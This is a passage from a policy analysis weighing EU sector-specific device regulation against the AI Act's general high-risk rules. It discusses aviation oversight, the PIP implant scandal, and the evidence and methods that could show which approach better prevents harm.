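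The Commission has not made the full comparison either. It published a cost-savings analysis with the device reform but no impact assessment, arguing that the key features of device law would stay the same. That reasoning is weak for the AI part, which changes the law that applies. An analysis of savings also leaves out any harm that the dropped rules would have prevented.

### Whether either approach prevents harm

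There is no direct evidence on this question yet, because the AI Act's high-risk rules have not started to apply and no Section B law appears to contain binding requirements based on them. The available evidence is about how quickly regulators write rules and how well sector checks have worked.

Both approaches have been slow. Critics are right that sector rules may come late, as the long wait for permission to produce driverless taxis in unlimited numbers shows, but the AI Act's standards and high-risk rules are late too.

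Aviation is the best example for supporters of sector law. EASA's proposed test of whether pilots can correct the AI's mistakes in an emergency is more precise than the AI Act's general article on oversight, and writing it required knowledge of cockpits. But EASA is a specialised agency with its own technical staff, whereas medical device law relies on dozens of notified bodies that compete for customers, so it may not work as well.

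The breast implant scandal shows how sector checks can fail. In 2010, French authorities discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system for years, and the company hid the evidence before announced visits. The EU later made unannounced audits compulsory, which the device reform would now cut back. The case did not involve AI, but a general AI law relying on the same notified bodies could fail in the same way. It suggests that the thoroughness of checks may matter more than which law contains the requirement.

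### What would settle the dispute

| What to compare | Result that would favour sector law | Result that would favour a general law |
|---|---|---|
| The machinery rules due in 2028 with the AI Act's articles | They arrive on time and cover training data and bias | They arrive late or leave these subjects out |
| Assessments of AI devices before and after August 2028 | They become much slower or more expensive | Time and cost hardly change |
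| Faults that notified bodies find in AI devices | Device law alone would have revealed nearly all of them | The AI Act's checks regularly reveal others |
| Hospitals' oversight of detectors with and without deployer duties | It is equally good | It is clearly better where the duties apply |

The first evidence will come from the new machinery rules. If they require robot makers to look for gaps in their training images, sector law will have kept one of the AI Act's most useful requirements. If they require only that the robot be safe, the critics will have been right that sector rules are a weak replacement.

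Researchers can compare hospitals because the exemption for older systems also covers deployers. They could compare private clinics whose detectors first went on sale just before the rules begin with clinics whose detectors first went on sale just after, checking how often each clinic reviews its detector's performance and how quickly it notices a fault. They would have to adjust for other differences between the clinics, since those that buy newer software may be better run anyway.

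Counting injuries would be the most direct test, but it needs large numbers of them. Suppose AI devices cause 200 serious incidents a year and better rules prevent a fifth of them. The fall from 200 to 160 would be about twice the typical chance difference between two years, so researchers could barely detect it. With 50 incidents a year, a fall to 40 would be no larger than the typical chance difference. Stricter rules may also lead companies to report more incidents, which could make safer devices look more dangerous.

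Studying the faults that notified bodies find before sale would give an answer sooner, without waiting for patients to be hurt. For each AI device, the notified body could record which faults it found and whether device law alone would have required it to look for them. The Commission could ask for these records in the annual reports that notified bodies must make from 2028.
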